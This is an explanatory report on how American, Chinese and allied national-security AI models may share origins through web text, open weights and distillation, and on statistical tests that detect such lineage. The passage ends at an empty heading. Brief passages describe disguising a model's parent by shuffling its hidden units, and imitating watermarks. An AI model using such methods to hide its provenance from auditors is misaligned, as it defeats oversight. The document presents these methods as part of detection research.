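# How far American, Chinese and allied national-security AI systems share common origins

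## What it means for two AI systems to share a lineage

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Governments, including those of the United States, its allies and China, now use such models for intelligence summaries, planning and staff papers. Developers build few of these models from scratch. They train them on text that other developers also use, start from existing models, or train them on other models' answers. A model's lineage is the record of its training text, its starting weights (the numbers inside a model that determine its output), and any other models whose outputs it learned from. Two systems share a lineage when those records overlap, which can happen even when the systems belong to rival governments.

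### How a model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first assemble a corpus, a collection of text largely from the internet, and remove duplicates and some harmful material. The next stage, pretraining, is the largest. The model receives the corpus as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and predicts each token from those before it. After a wrong guess, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly, and the process repeats over billions or trillions of examples. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system built from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

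Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no particular job. Fine-tuning trains it further for a particular job, using a smaller and more specialised set of data. A hospital might use radiology images, and an army might use its manuals and past orders. Developers also reward outputs that human raters or automatic checks approve. Both steps need far less computing power than pretraining, so an organisation without much money or many chips will usually start from someone else's base model.

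A deployed model is normally one part of a larger system that also has a chat window, filters, search tools and access to files. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with such parts. Two ministries can therefore use products with different names and functions that run the same model, and their staff may not know this.

### Open-weight and closed models

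Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access through a paid service. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model, whatever its licence says. Open-weight models usually don't meet programmers' definition of open source. Meta, for instance, has released its Llama models under a restrictive licence and without the training code. Outsiders can inspect all of an open-weight model's weights but may still not know what text it was trained on.

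Open weights have practical advantages for military buyers, who can run the model on an isolated network, adapt it with secret documents, and never send a query to a foreign company. But the developer can no longer see how the model is used. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 review by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted that American developers cannot determine when or how rival states use their published weights for military research. Nobody can recall the weights, and users may never install a corrected version, whereas a closed provider can send a repair to every customer at once. Buyers who choose open weights lose only a modest amount of quality. The *International AI Safety Report* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)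 put the gap at only several months.

### Three routes to a common origin

Two hypothetical rival states, Norvia and Meridia, each have a defence ministry that uses an AI assistant to help write assessments of the other. The assistants could share an origin through common training text, common weights or distillation, and the type of shared origin matters a good deal.

Suppose a Norvian company and a Meridian company each pretrain a model from scratch on the same public collection of web pages, many of which repeat a wrong figure for the depth of a harbour in a neighbouring country. Both models may well absorb the error, along with the pages' broader biases about which events are important and which explanations to prefer, and their thin coverage of some regions. The shared pages give the models little else in common, because the companies filter them differently, add their own text and fine-tune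 separately. There is no particular reason for a technical flaw specific to one model's weights to appear in the other's. Shared training text is the loosest of these ties and almost certainly the most widespread, since nearly every large developer uses text from the public internet.

Now suppose that both ministries download the same open-weight model and each fine-tunes it on its own files. Both assistants start with everything the base model contained, including the harbour figure and the weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists vulnerability to adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave, among the flaws that adopters inherit. Because Norvia has the base model on its own computers, it can take its time searching for an input that breaks it, and that input may also break the version used by its rival, Meridia.

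Norvia's fine-tuning, including its secret files and its adjustments to the model's caution or tone, never reaches Meridia. It is unclear how much of the common base still shows after two separate rounds of fine-tuning. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, compared Llama 3.1 70B with Hermes 3, which the company Nous Research built on the same base weights, by eliciting their preferences over 15 outcomes such as shutdown and human oversight. The two profiles were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05 (1 is perfect agreement), while Llama's correlated at 0.60 with that of a Chinese model from DeepSeek. This is weak evidence because Hermes returned a usable answer only 37 per cent of the time and, as Hung concedes, a profile that is mostly noise will not correlate with any other.

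Distillation does not require published weights. Suppose the Norvian company sells access to its closed model. A Meridian developer opens accounts, asks the model a great many questions, and trains its own model on the answers. The Norvian model is then the teacher, and the Meridian model is the student. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, gave Google's Gemini Flash series as an example. Toner leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

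A student learns facts, ways of working through a problem, turns of phrase, and plausibly some habits of judgement from its teacher's answers. If the Norvian model tends to treat naval exercises as bluff, its Meridian student may do the same. The student does not receive the teacher's weights, or any ability that the questions never drew out. Toner told the senators that distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale, though it can let a developer speed up or skip parts of the training. Someone who stole the weights would have the whole capability at once and could modify it freely. Some researchers have nonetheless used distillation to fine-tune highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art teacher, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

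Real lineages mix these routes. DeepSeek made two small models by taking weights from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family and training them on answers from its own R1 model, so each has two parents. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) tested these two and twelve models that other developers later built from them, and detected R1's influence in all fourteen. Lineages can also be longer. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe tenders (published requests for suppliers to bid) in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA) asked for systems using DeepSeek's models. They also note reports that DeepSeek distilled American models. If those reports are right, a line of descent runs from an American company to a Chinese military buyer, although the two never dealt with each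 other.

### Rivals, allies and shared suppliers

Allies often overlap on purpose. They buy the same products so that their staffs can exchange files and follow common procedures, and they generally know about the overlap. Their risk is false corroboration. If two allied intelligence services reach the same view of a crisis with help from the same model, a minister may count two independent opinions when there is little more than one. Overlap between rivals is unplanned, and both sides may be unaware of it. A single release of weights can produce both situations. NTIA expected open American models to deepen cooperation with partners such as South Korea, France and Poland, and warned in the same document that rival states could build those models into military planning.

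Sharing a supplier is different from sharing a model. Two governments may buy different models from one company, or use different suppliers whose systems are built on the same open-weight model. A shared supplier exposes both governments to the same outage or change of terms, while a shared model exposes them to the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated one job market in which every employer screened applicants with the same model, and another in which each employer used a random model from the same company. Models from the same company do seem somewhat more likely to make the same mistakes. On one public leaderboard, when two models both missed a question, they picked the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often if one company had made both, other things being equal.

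Chips have even less to do with lineage. McFaul and Bresnick group Chinese models trained on American-designed chips with Chinese models distilled from American ones, which is reasonable in an argument about export controls. Tracing lineage requires separating the two, because a chip performs the calculations but adds no text, weights or answers to the model.

### Why a common origin matters

Two governments whose AI advisers share an origin may make the same mistake at the same time, whereas when two rival staffs reason separately, one may catch what the other has missed. Suppose both governments' assistants underestimate how fast a border incident can escalate. Each government then takes a risk, believing the other will back down, and neither assistant is likely to flag the error. Consulting a second model with the same origin would not help much.

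Different models often seem to make the same mistakes. On another leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that when two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with one third by chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, whereas the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Part of this correlation comes from the measure itself, since when an improbable event happens, every forecaster's error is in the same direction, but that applies to the humans too.

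None of this shows that shared lineage causes the shared errors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google built their models separately. Spiro suggests overlapping web text, similar fine-tuning and similar internal design as possible explanations, but could not separate their effects. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used. They gave each question a difficulty and each model an ability, used these to predict how often the model should be right, and counted only the agreement beyond what those predictions implied. Much of the apparent shared error shrank, and in some cases models agreed slightly less than predicted.

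Jo and colleagues rightly do not conclude that the worry was unfounded, because their method would record a blind spot shared by every model in a sample as a hard question. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the excess agreement became indistinguishable from noise, but it reappeared as they added models from other companies.

Internal similarity between models is also unreliable evidence of shared lineage. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) tested whether an internal structure found in many small models comes from shared lineage. Two models trained from scratch, without distillation from another model, showed the structure more strongly than two Llama models that Meta had distilled from a larger one.

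Overlapping training material does not guarantee the same advice either. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a wargame in which every model escalated at first and none had backed down by the end of a simulated 14-day crisis, but it also describes a comparison in which a small Llama model escalated far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), newer models also differed substantially from each other, and adding a deadline could change one model's conduct dramatically. Shared lineage may cause shared errors, but a mistake common to two related models does not prove that their lineage caused it.

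### What the public record can establish

Claims about overlap need evidence about what a system descends from and whether anyone uses it. The table lists evidence of use from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Patent | Someone has claimed an invention and described how it would work | Whether anyone built it |
| Research paper | Named people built or tested something, often on a stated base model | Whether it left the laboratory |
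| Company announcement | A seller says that it has a product or a customer | Whether the product works as described, and which model is inside |
| Tender | A buyer wanted something, sometimes a model it named | Whether anyone delivered it |
| Contract award | A buyer chose a supplier, often at a stated price | Whether delivery and use followed |
| Confirmed deployment | The user or independent reporting confirms that the system is in service | How far staff rely on it, and sometimes its lineage |

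If sources were ranked as evidence of lineage, research papers would be near the top, because researchers usually name their base model. ChatBIT's researchers, for example, named Meta's Llama as the base of their Chinese military chatbot. Statistical tests can sometimes check such claims, but Ogawa (2026) observes in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that the provenance of fine-tuned models still rests on self-reports.

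CSET has assembled two large collections of PLA documents from 2023 and 2024. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) analysed 2,857 AI-related contract awards. The 2,090 that stated a value totalled $535.5 million, a small fraction of Chinese military spending. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 tenders. Most of those reviewed had small budgets and short schedules, often three to six months, which suggests experiments more than equipment for the whole force. The tenders are no longer online and the paper withholds references to individual documents, so outsiders cannot easily check its interpretation.

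News reports often combine several kinds of evidence. Reuters (2025) reviewed procurement notices and patents for signs of Huawei chips in Chinese military work. It also quoted an analyst who, after reviewing several hundred tenders, described growing PLA use of contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters could not confirm this independently. The evidence about hardware still depends on the contractors' own claims, however many tenders the analyst read.

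Most military use is secret, so the public record misses systems that exist. McFaul and colleagues had no classified documents and say that their analysis "almost certainly underestimates" what the Chinese defence sector buys. A firm that does well on a public contract may go on to invitation-only or sole-source work that never appears in such data. The record also includes systems that never came to anything, such as unfilled tenders and prototypes nobody adopted. American and allied governments keep secrets too, and the companies behind the most advanced closed models disclose little about their training data, so even when a deployment is confirmed, the system's lineage may be unknown. McFaul and Bresnick, who have read thousands of the PLA's procurement documents, say that these do not support comprehensive claims about its adoption of military AI.

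## How a shared origin can be tested

Developers' reports of a model's lineage have large gaps. Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, has a field for naming a model's parent, but filling it in is optional and nobody checks the entries. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60 per cent of the library's models had no documented parent.

An outsider who doubts a developer's account of a model's origin can compare the model's weights or answers with those of its suspected source. Comparing weights works very well when the tester has both files, though it cannot detect distillation. Comparing answers is possible with any model the tester can query, but is much less reliable.

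### Comparing two sets of weights

A language model is a stack of layers, each containing thousands of hidden units, which are small calculations that each respond to some pattern in the text. Before pretraining, the developer's software fills the model's weights with random numbers, which largely determine the role each unit takes on during training. A unit that responds to dates might be unit 12 in one model and unit 7,431 in another, even if both learned from the same text. Shuffling the units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's answers.

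Fine-tuning adjusts the units but has no reason to rearrange them. Unit 12 of a fine-tuned model therefore still resembles unit 12 of its base model more than any other unit, whereas two models with separate random starts should show no such alignment. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to reject, is that the two models grew from independent random starting weights. For two models of the same design, the test runs as follows:

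1. Take the same layer from both models, and from each take the table of weights leading into the hidden units, with one row per unit.
2. Compare every row in the first table with every row in the second, using cosine similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing of units that makes the total similarity as high as possible.
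4. Check whether units pair with partners in the same position. The statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)), where h is the number of units and d is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's.
5. Convert r into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high if the null hypothesis is true. Every order of partners is then equally likely, so statisticians know how r should vary.
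6. Combine the p-values from all the layers. With 32 layers, the sum of −2 ln p follows a chi-squared distribution with 64 degrees of freedom under the null hypothesis.

Suppose a layer had only five units. In a fine-tuned copy, each unit would pair with the unit of the same number, and r would be 1. In an unrelated model, units 1 to 5 might pair with units 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, so the squared differences would add up to 26 and r would be −0.3. A perfect match between five units would happen by luck once in 120 tries, but luck is not a plausible explanation for a perfect match between thousands.

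Zhu and colleagues also ran a cruder version of the test that needs no formula for r. They measured the distance between two models' weights, shuffled one model's units 99 times, and checked whether the original distance was smaller than the distances after shuffling. This version can't produce a p-value below 0.01, but its logic is easier to follow.

Researchers tried the tests on 21 public models with the same design as Llama 7B. Six had been pretrained from scratch, and the rest were fine-tunes of those six. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 shared an ancestor, and the tests identified all of them. Comparing Llama 2 with its own fine-tunes gave p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number the software could store, even for Llemma, which had trained on a further 750 billion tokens. Comparing Llama 2 with the original Llama, which Meta pretrained separately, gave a p-value of 0.60,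 which is no evidence of a shared origin. The same method linked Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2 70B.

Shared training text might have produced the alignment, so Zhu and colleagues trained two models of identical design on the same text, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. At four points in training, the weight test gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) compared four small models and found clear alignment between those with the same starting weights, even when they were trained on different text. They found no significant alignment between models with different starting weights, even when the text was the same.

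These tests can therefore detect only common weights. Two models trained on the same web pages count as independent, and so do a teacher and its distilled student. Bin Adil and Aamir note that no weight-based method can detect distillation.

### Hiding a parent, and missing one

A developer who wanted to hide a model's parent could shuffle the hidden units after fine-tuning. The model's answers would not change, but the test above would miss the relationship. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test to catch this. In Llama-style models, two tables of weights feed each hidden unit, and both must be shuffled the same way for the model to keep working. The second test matches the two models' hidden units twice, once using each table, and measures whether the matches agree. It identified all the related pairs of models, and on 141 unrelated pairs its results were distributed much as valid p-values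 should be. It also still worked when individual layers were retrained from scratch. The test has no mathematical guarantee, though, because nobody can list every way of disguising a model.

Zhang and Goldstein compare the numbers that represent the same word fragments in two models. They replaced the whole vocabulary of a small Qwen model, retrained it on 12 billion tokens, and still found the link to the original, with a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. The match also stayed almost perfect when they added enough random noise to the weights to bring the model's score on a standard exam close to guessing. A military developer with a large budget might be better able to hide the link, and Bin Adil and Aamir say explicitly that their own tool does not cover developers who can retrain on a large scale.

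A test can also miss a relationship that nobody is trying to hide. The South Korean company Upstage built SOLAR-10.7B, an early model, by copying layers from Mistral 7B and training them further. Zhang and Goldstein's method correctly found that the copied layers were Mistral's first 24 followed by its last 24. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool returned "no match" because the two models have different numbers of layers. On the easier cases in its main benchmark, the tool identified the right parent for all 13 models and raised no false alarms among 107 unrelated pairs, though the benchmark is small.

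A positive result does not fully establish how models are related. Zhang and Goldstein cannot tell which of three related models is closest to which. *Witness Overlap* (2026) uses additional models to investigate which models in a family descend from which others. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares how two models redistribute their attention, the weight they give to earlier words, when one word in a prompt changes. This separated Llama 2's descendants from a Qwen model, but the tester needs access to the internal workings of both models while they run.

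### Pangu and Qwen

On 4 July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused the Chinese company Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), used a much simpler measure than matching hidden units. Each layer of a model has four tables of weights that control attention. Yoon and colleagues calculated how widely the numbers in each table vary (their standard deviation), plotted this from the first layer to the last, and correlated the curves between models.

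For Pangu and Qwen, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. As a baseline, Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models and found that most correlations fell between 0.3 and 0.7. They also showed strong similarities in a model that Alibaba had openly converted from an ordinary design to a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the model works on each token. They argued that Huawei had done the same and then trained the result on trillions more tokens.

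Huawei's research lab denied this the next day. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy. Zhang (2025), reporting for the business site TMTPost, noted another part of the accusation, that Huawei's published code contained a Qwen copyright notice. The notice is decent evidence that Huawei reused some code, but it reveals little about the weights, since a company can borrow a program for running models and still train its own.

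Much of the public argument concerned the 0.927 correlation alone, but that figure is less impressive when compared with the baseline. Unrelated models already correlate at around 0.5, and pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. A model has only a few dozen layers, so each curve has few points, and two curves that both rise smoothly with depth will correlate even if the models have no shared history.

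Later studies reached different conclusions about the measure's reliability. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) found that it gave high scores even to models of independent origin, which would undermine the accusation. But Zhang and Goldstein found that it distinguished related from unrelated models on a public benchmark with 99.6 per cent accuracy. They list Pangu as a model of "unclear origin", which seems about right. Even if HonestAGI was correct, this would link Pangu to another Chinese company's model, not to an American one.

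### Solar and GLM

On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the South Korean start-up Sionic AI, made a similar accusation, claiming that Upstage's Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu. Upstage was competing in South Korea's national model programme, which required entrants to train from scratch. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko's evidence was that certain LayerNorm weights, the numbers a layer uses to rescale the signals passing through it, were 96.8 per cent similar in the two models.

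Upstage held a public session the next day and broadcast it live. KoreaTechDesk reported that the company showed training logs, saved intermediate versions of the model, and error curves that began high and fell gradually, as expected when training starts from random weights. A machine-learning researcher at the Korean company Kakao also rejected the claim, according to Digital Today. Ko apologised on 3 January for publishing before fully checking the analysis.

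The mistake was using cosine similarity to compare LayerNorm weights. These weights are nearly all positive, and developers usually start them at 1. Any two lists of positive numbers of similar size have a cosine similarity close to 1, even if the numbers vary in different ways. For example, the lists 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 run in opposite order, but their cosine similarity is 0.99. Their Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average before comparing them, is −1.

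Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* repeated the comparison with this correction and two controls. One was INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM, and the other was Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently.

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Known fine-tune | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.94 to 0.99, depending on the layer | 0.01 |
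| Phi and Solar | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By the original measure, Microsoft's model looked as much like a copy of GLM as Solar did. Mismatched layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.94, nearly as high as the 0.95 for matched layers. Ko would have found this problem before publishing by running one comparison with any unrelated model.

The revised figures remove the evidence for copying, but they do not prove that Solar is independent. Sionic AI says that LayerNorm weights alone cannot settle the question, and the ones it compared make up less than 0.0002 per cent of the model. KoreaTechDesk reported Upstage's statistic that only 0.0004 per cent of Solar's weights matched GLM's. All of Solar's LayerNorm weights would make up about the same share, so the figure probably reflects how few weights Ko compared rather than how much the two models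 differ. The training records are stronger evidence, but only Upstage could supply them.

### Testing from answers alone

With a closed model, an outsider can usually only send prompts and read the replies. The best prompts are ones that few models could answer. In 2024 investigators suspected that a project called Llama3-V had copied MiniCPM, a Chinese model that can read images. According to Zhang and Goldstein, the test used rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing, and asked for the modern characters. Two models are unlikely to share such an obscure skill by accident. A developer can also plant a fingerprint by training its model to give a secret reply to an odd phrase. Both methods depend on private knowledge that a third party seldom has.

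Ordinary questions are a poor way to tell whether two models share an origin. Zhu and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to the next token and found that CodeLlama, a fine-tune of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than the independently trained Amber did. Unrelated models also tend to give similar answers to open-ended questions.

*Beyond QA Matching* (2026) fingerprints models by how their output probabilities respond to small changes in the prompt. Its benchmark has 34 open-weight models and 411 pairs, and the wrong answers include siblings and more distant ancestors. Picking out the direct parent from these is much harder than recognising a family, and closer to what an investigator would want. But the method needs output probabilities, which many chat services do not show. *Stemma* (2026), another fingerprinting paper, warns in its ethics statement against using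 its scores as the sole basis for attribution and recommends checking them against development records.

Watermarks might in principle reveal distillation. In one common scheme, which Yoon and colleagues describe, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the model slightly favours words from one of them. Readers don't notice the bias, but the key's owner can detect it by counting the words from each list. A student model trained on enough watermarked answers may pick up the same preference. The teacher's developer could then look for it in the student's output, provided the watermark was in place before the student's developer collected the answers. Rewriting those answers with another model would destroy much of the pattern, and further training can weaken it. Some attackers have also imitated a company's watermark, so a positive result might point to the wrong teacher.

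### When a model names the wrong maker

Chatbots asked who built them sometimes name a rival company, which looks like evidence of distillation. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tried to measure distillation systematically. They used adversarial prompts to ask eight models about their developers, partners and locations, and had another model judge whether each reply contradicted the facts. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the largest number of suspicious replies, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none.

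DeepSeek-V3 claimed another identity in 25 per cent of attempts. The rate fell to 7 per cent when Lee and colleagues counted only replies that named another model or company when the prompt had not named one. Much of the effect may therefore come from suggestion in the prompts, and the researchers concede that some prompts could have induced false answers.

The more basic objection is that the public web now contains many chatbot transcripts. A model pretrained on pages in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT may learn to do the same, even if its developer never queried OpenAI's models. Lee and colleagues accept that this happens, and one of their results supports it. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B claimed a false identity in about 29 per cent of attempts, compared with 17 to 21 per cent for the base versions of Qwen2.5. After fine-tuning, Llama's rate dropped to 8 per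 cent, and that of the smallest Qwen model tested fell from 21 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The test seems to measure how carefully a developer corrected what the model says about itself at least as much as where its training data came from.

The test can also miss real distillation. Microsoft trained Phi-4 heavily on GPT output, but Phi-4 did not get the highest score, and it mostly named Microsoft, alone or with OpenAI, as its maker. Qwen-Max is the most interesting exception to the explanation that models pick up false identities from web text. About 32 per cent of its false identities referred to Claude, which presumably appears in far fewer web transcripts than ChatGPT. This justifies further investigation but does not establish that Alibaba trained on Claude's answers.

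For their second measure, Lee and colleagues had a judge model rate, from 1 to 5, how closely each model's answers resembled those of GPT-4o in style, logic and detail. The questions covered general reasoning, mathematics and everyday instructions. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10, Claude 3.74 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63. Llama had the lowest of these scores, although its base version often misidentified itself.

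These numbers have the same weakness as the 96.8 per cent in the Solar dispute, because nobody knows what two good but unrelated models would score. As a check, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model and its similarity rose, but they trained it on the same data they used for the evaluation. Their results for models whose teacher is known are more informative. On mathematics questions, a Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 scored 3.78 for similarity to R1, its teacher, and 3.76 for similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview. R1 itself scored 4.68 against o1-preview. A tester who didn't already know the teacher could hardly have identified it from those scores.

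### Systems that outsiders cannot reach

A classified assistant normally runs on an isolated network. Its weights stay there, and only cleared staff can query it, so outsiders cannot run any of these tests on it directly.

If a procurement document or research paper names an open-weight base model, an outsider can test the public version and learn something about its ancestry. The results apply to the military system only if the document is accurate and nobody has since replaced the base model, which a contractor might do without public notice. A few leaked pages of output would help very little, because the reader would not know the prompts, or which phrases came from the model and which from the documents it had searched. Leaked weights would be more useful, since researchers were able to test Miqu only because someone had leaked it.

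An insider could run the test easily. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool runs on an ordinary laptop, and its fingerprints of 37 base models fit in a 57-megabyte file. A cleared employee with permission could copy both onto the isolated network and check an assistant against those models without sending any weights outside. Checking it against a closed model would also require that model's weights, and the test would not show whether the assistant had learned from another model's answers.

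## Web text and data suppliers used by both countries

Comparing two models' weights cannot show that they learned from the same text, so the evidence for shared training text comes mostly from what developers publish about their own data. In 2023 and early 2024, several developers named their sources, and the American and Chinese lists overlapped considerably. Developers have since published much less. American companies also write specialised training data to order and sell it to laboratories in both countries. There is far less of this material than web text, but buyers and sellers leave records in the form of contracts and revenue figures.

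### From web pages to a corpus

Most large corpora begin with Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied web pages since 2007 and gives the copies away. A laboratory in Hangzhou can download the files as easily as one in California. The archive holds more than 300 billion pages. The organisation says it adds 3 to 5 billion a month, although the April 2026 index on Hugging Face has only 2.19 billion entries.

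Raw web pages make poor training text because they are full of menus, adverts and spam, and many are copies of other pages. A developer first extracts the main text. A small program then predicts the language of each page, and simple rules remove pages with problems such as too many repeated lines. Next, the developer looks for near-copies by comparing short runs of words. Finally, the developer trains a classifier on writing it likes, scores the remaining pages with the classifier, and keeps the best.

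Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, reduced 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl to 3.8 trillion, less than 2 per cent. They trained their last classifier on examples of chatbot instructions and on popular answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, so a developer who chose different examples would have kept different pages.

Many developers avoid this work by using a dataset that someone else has filtered. Google published C4, made from a single month's crawl, in 2019. Hugging Face published FineWeb, which has 15 trillion tokens from 96 crawls, in 2024. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) found a significant amount of text from US military websites in C4, so any Chinese developer who uses C4 is training on that text too.

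Two developers who use Common Crawl archives from different months may still train on much of the same text. When the Chinese company DeepSeek searched 91 crawls for near-copies, it discarded 89.8 per cent of the documents. Common Crawl reports that its monthly archives share very little identical content, about as much as the 1 per cent error in the measurement. But that figure includes only exact copies, so a page with a new date or advert counts as new.

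Common Crawl consists mostly of non-Chinese pages. English is the main language of a little over 40 per cent of pages in recent crawls, and Chinese of about 5 per cent. A language detector assigns each page one main language, and the shares exclude pages it cannot identify, as Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* explains. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, estimates that the web as a whole is 20.08 per cent English and 19.04 per cent Chinese. If that is roughly right, the Chinese share of Common Crawl is about a quarter of the Chinese share of the whole web, while the English share is about double. The whole-web estimate is shaky, however, and OBDILCI puts Chinese at only 2.77 per cent among the million most visited sites.

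### What developers have disclosed

Meta's paper on the first LLaMA model (Touvron and colleagues, 2023) is still one of the fullest accounts of a major developer's training data. Meta trained the largest versions on 1.4 trillion tokens. Pages that Meta filtered from Common Crawl made up 67 per cent of the mixture, and C4, which is also derived from Common Crawl, made up another 15 per cent, bringing Common Crawl's total share to 82 per cent. GitHub code, Wikipedia and books contributed 4.5 per cent each, scientific preprints 2.5 per cent, and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 2 per cent. Meta discarded non-English pages when it filtered Common Crawl, and none of the 20 Wikipedia languages it used was Chinese.

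In 2023 and 2024, the leading developers in both countries were filtering the same archive, Common Crawl. DeepSeek's paper on its first general language model, published in January 2024, named it as a source, as did the company's DeepSeekMath paper a month later. For DeepSeekMath, DeepSeek trained a classifier to recognise mathematical pages, ran it over Common Crawl several times, and collected 35.5 million pages containing 120 billion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen team took tutorials, documentation and blogs about programming from Common Crawl to build Qwen2.5-Coder.

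Their later papers give totals and broad categories but few sources.

| Model | Tokens | Languages | Sources named |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (Meta, 2023) | 1.4 trillion | Almost all English | Seven, with percentages |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | About 15 trillion | 8 per cent multilingual text | None, only four broad categories |
| DeepSeek LLM (2023) | 2 trillion | Chinese and English, split not stated | Common Crawl |
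| DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | 8.1 trillion | 12 per cent more Chinese than English | None |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 14.8 trillion | Chinese, English and others, no shares | None |
| Qwen (Alibaba, 2023) | Up to 3 trillion | Largely Chinese and English | Types only, such as web pages, books and code |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) | 36 trillion | 119 languages and dialects, no shares | Types only |

OpenAI had already stopped. Its report on GPT-4 in 2023 withheld the construction of the dataset altogether, citing competition and safety.

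Developers may also share sources that they don't disclose. In a 2024 paper on DeepSeek-VL, a model that reads images, DeepSeek mentioned 860,000 English and 180,000 Chinese e-books from Anna's Archive, a search engine for pirated books. A year later, authors suing Meta for copyright infringement told an American court that the company had downloaded at least 81.7 terabytes from pirate libraries through the same site. Meta had not named the site in its papers. This doesn't show how many books the two companies have in common, but a source that a company doesn't name isn't necessarily exclusive to it.

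### Corpora built in China

Common Crawl has little Chinese text, so Chinese institutions have built their own collections. In 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence described WuDaoCorpora, which had about 3 terabytes of text from 822 million web pages. The academy published a small part of it. SkyPile-150B, from the company Kunlun, has 150 billion tokens from 233 million Chinese web pages. The first release of Chinese Corpora Internet, another project of the Beijing academy, was only 104 gigabytes and came from sites in mainland China that its compilers considered trustworthy.

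Some datasets compiled in China draw on the same source as American ones. ChineseWebText, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, contains 1.42 terabytes of Chinese text extracted from Common Crawl. The Shanghai AI Laboratory made WanJuan-CC from about 68 billion English documents in the same archive. It selected a trillion tokens and published a tenth of them.

The public Chinese collections are also too small to supply a large model. SkyPile would make up about 1 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's training text. Most of the Chinese half of such a corpus must therefore come from companies' own crawls and platforms or from licensed material. American developers probably have little of this text.

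### A rough estimate of the overlap

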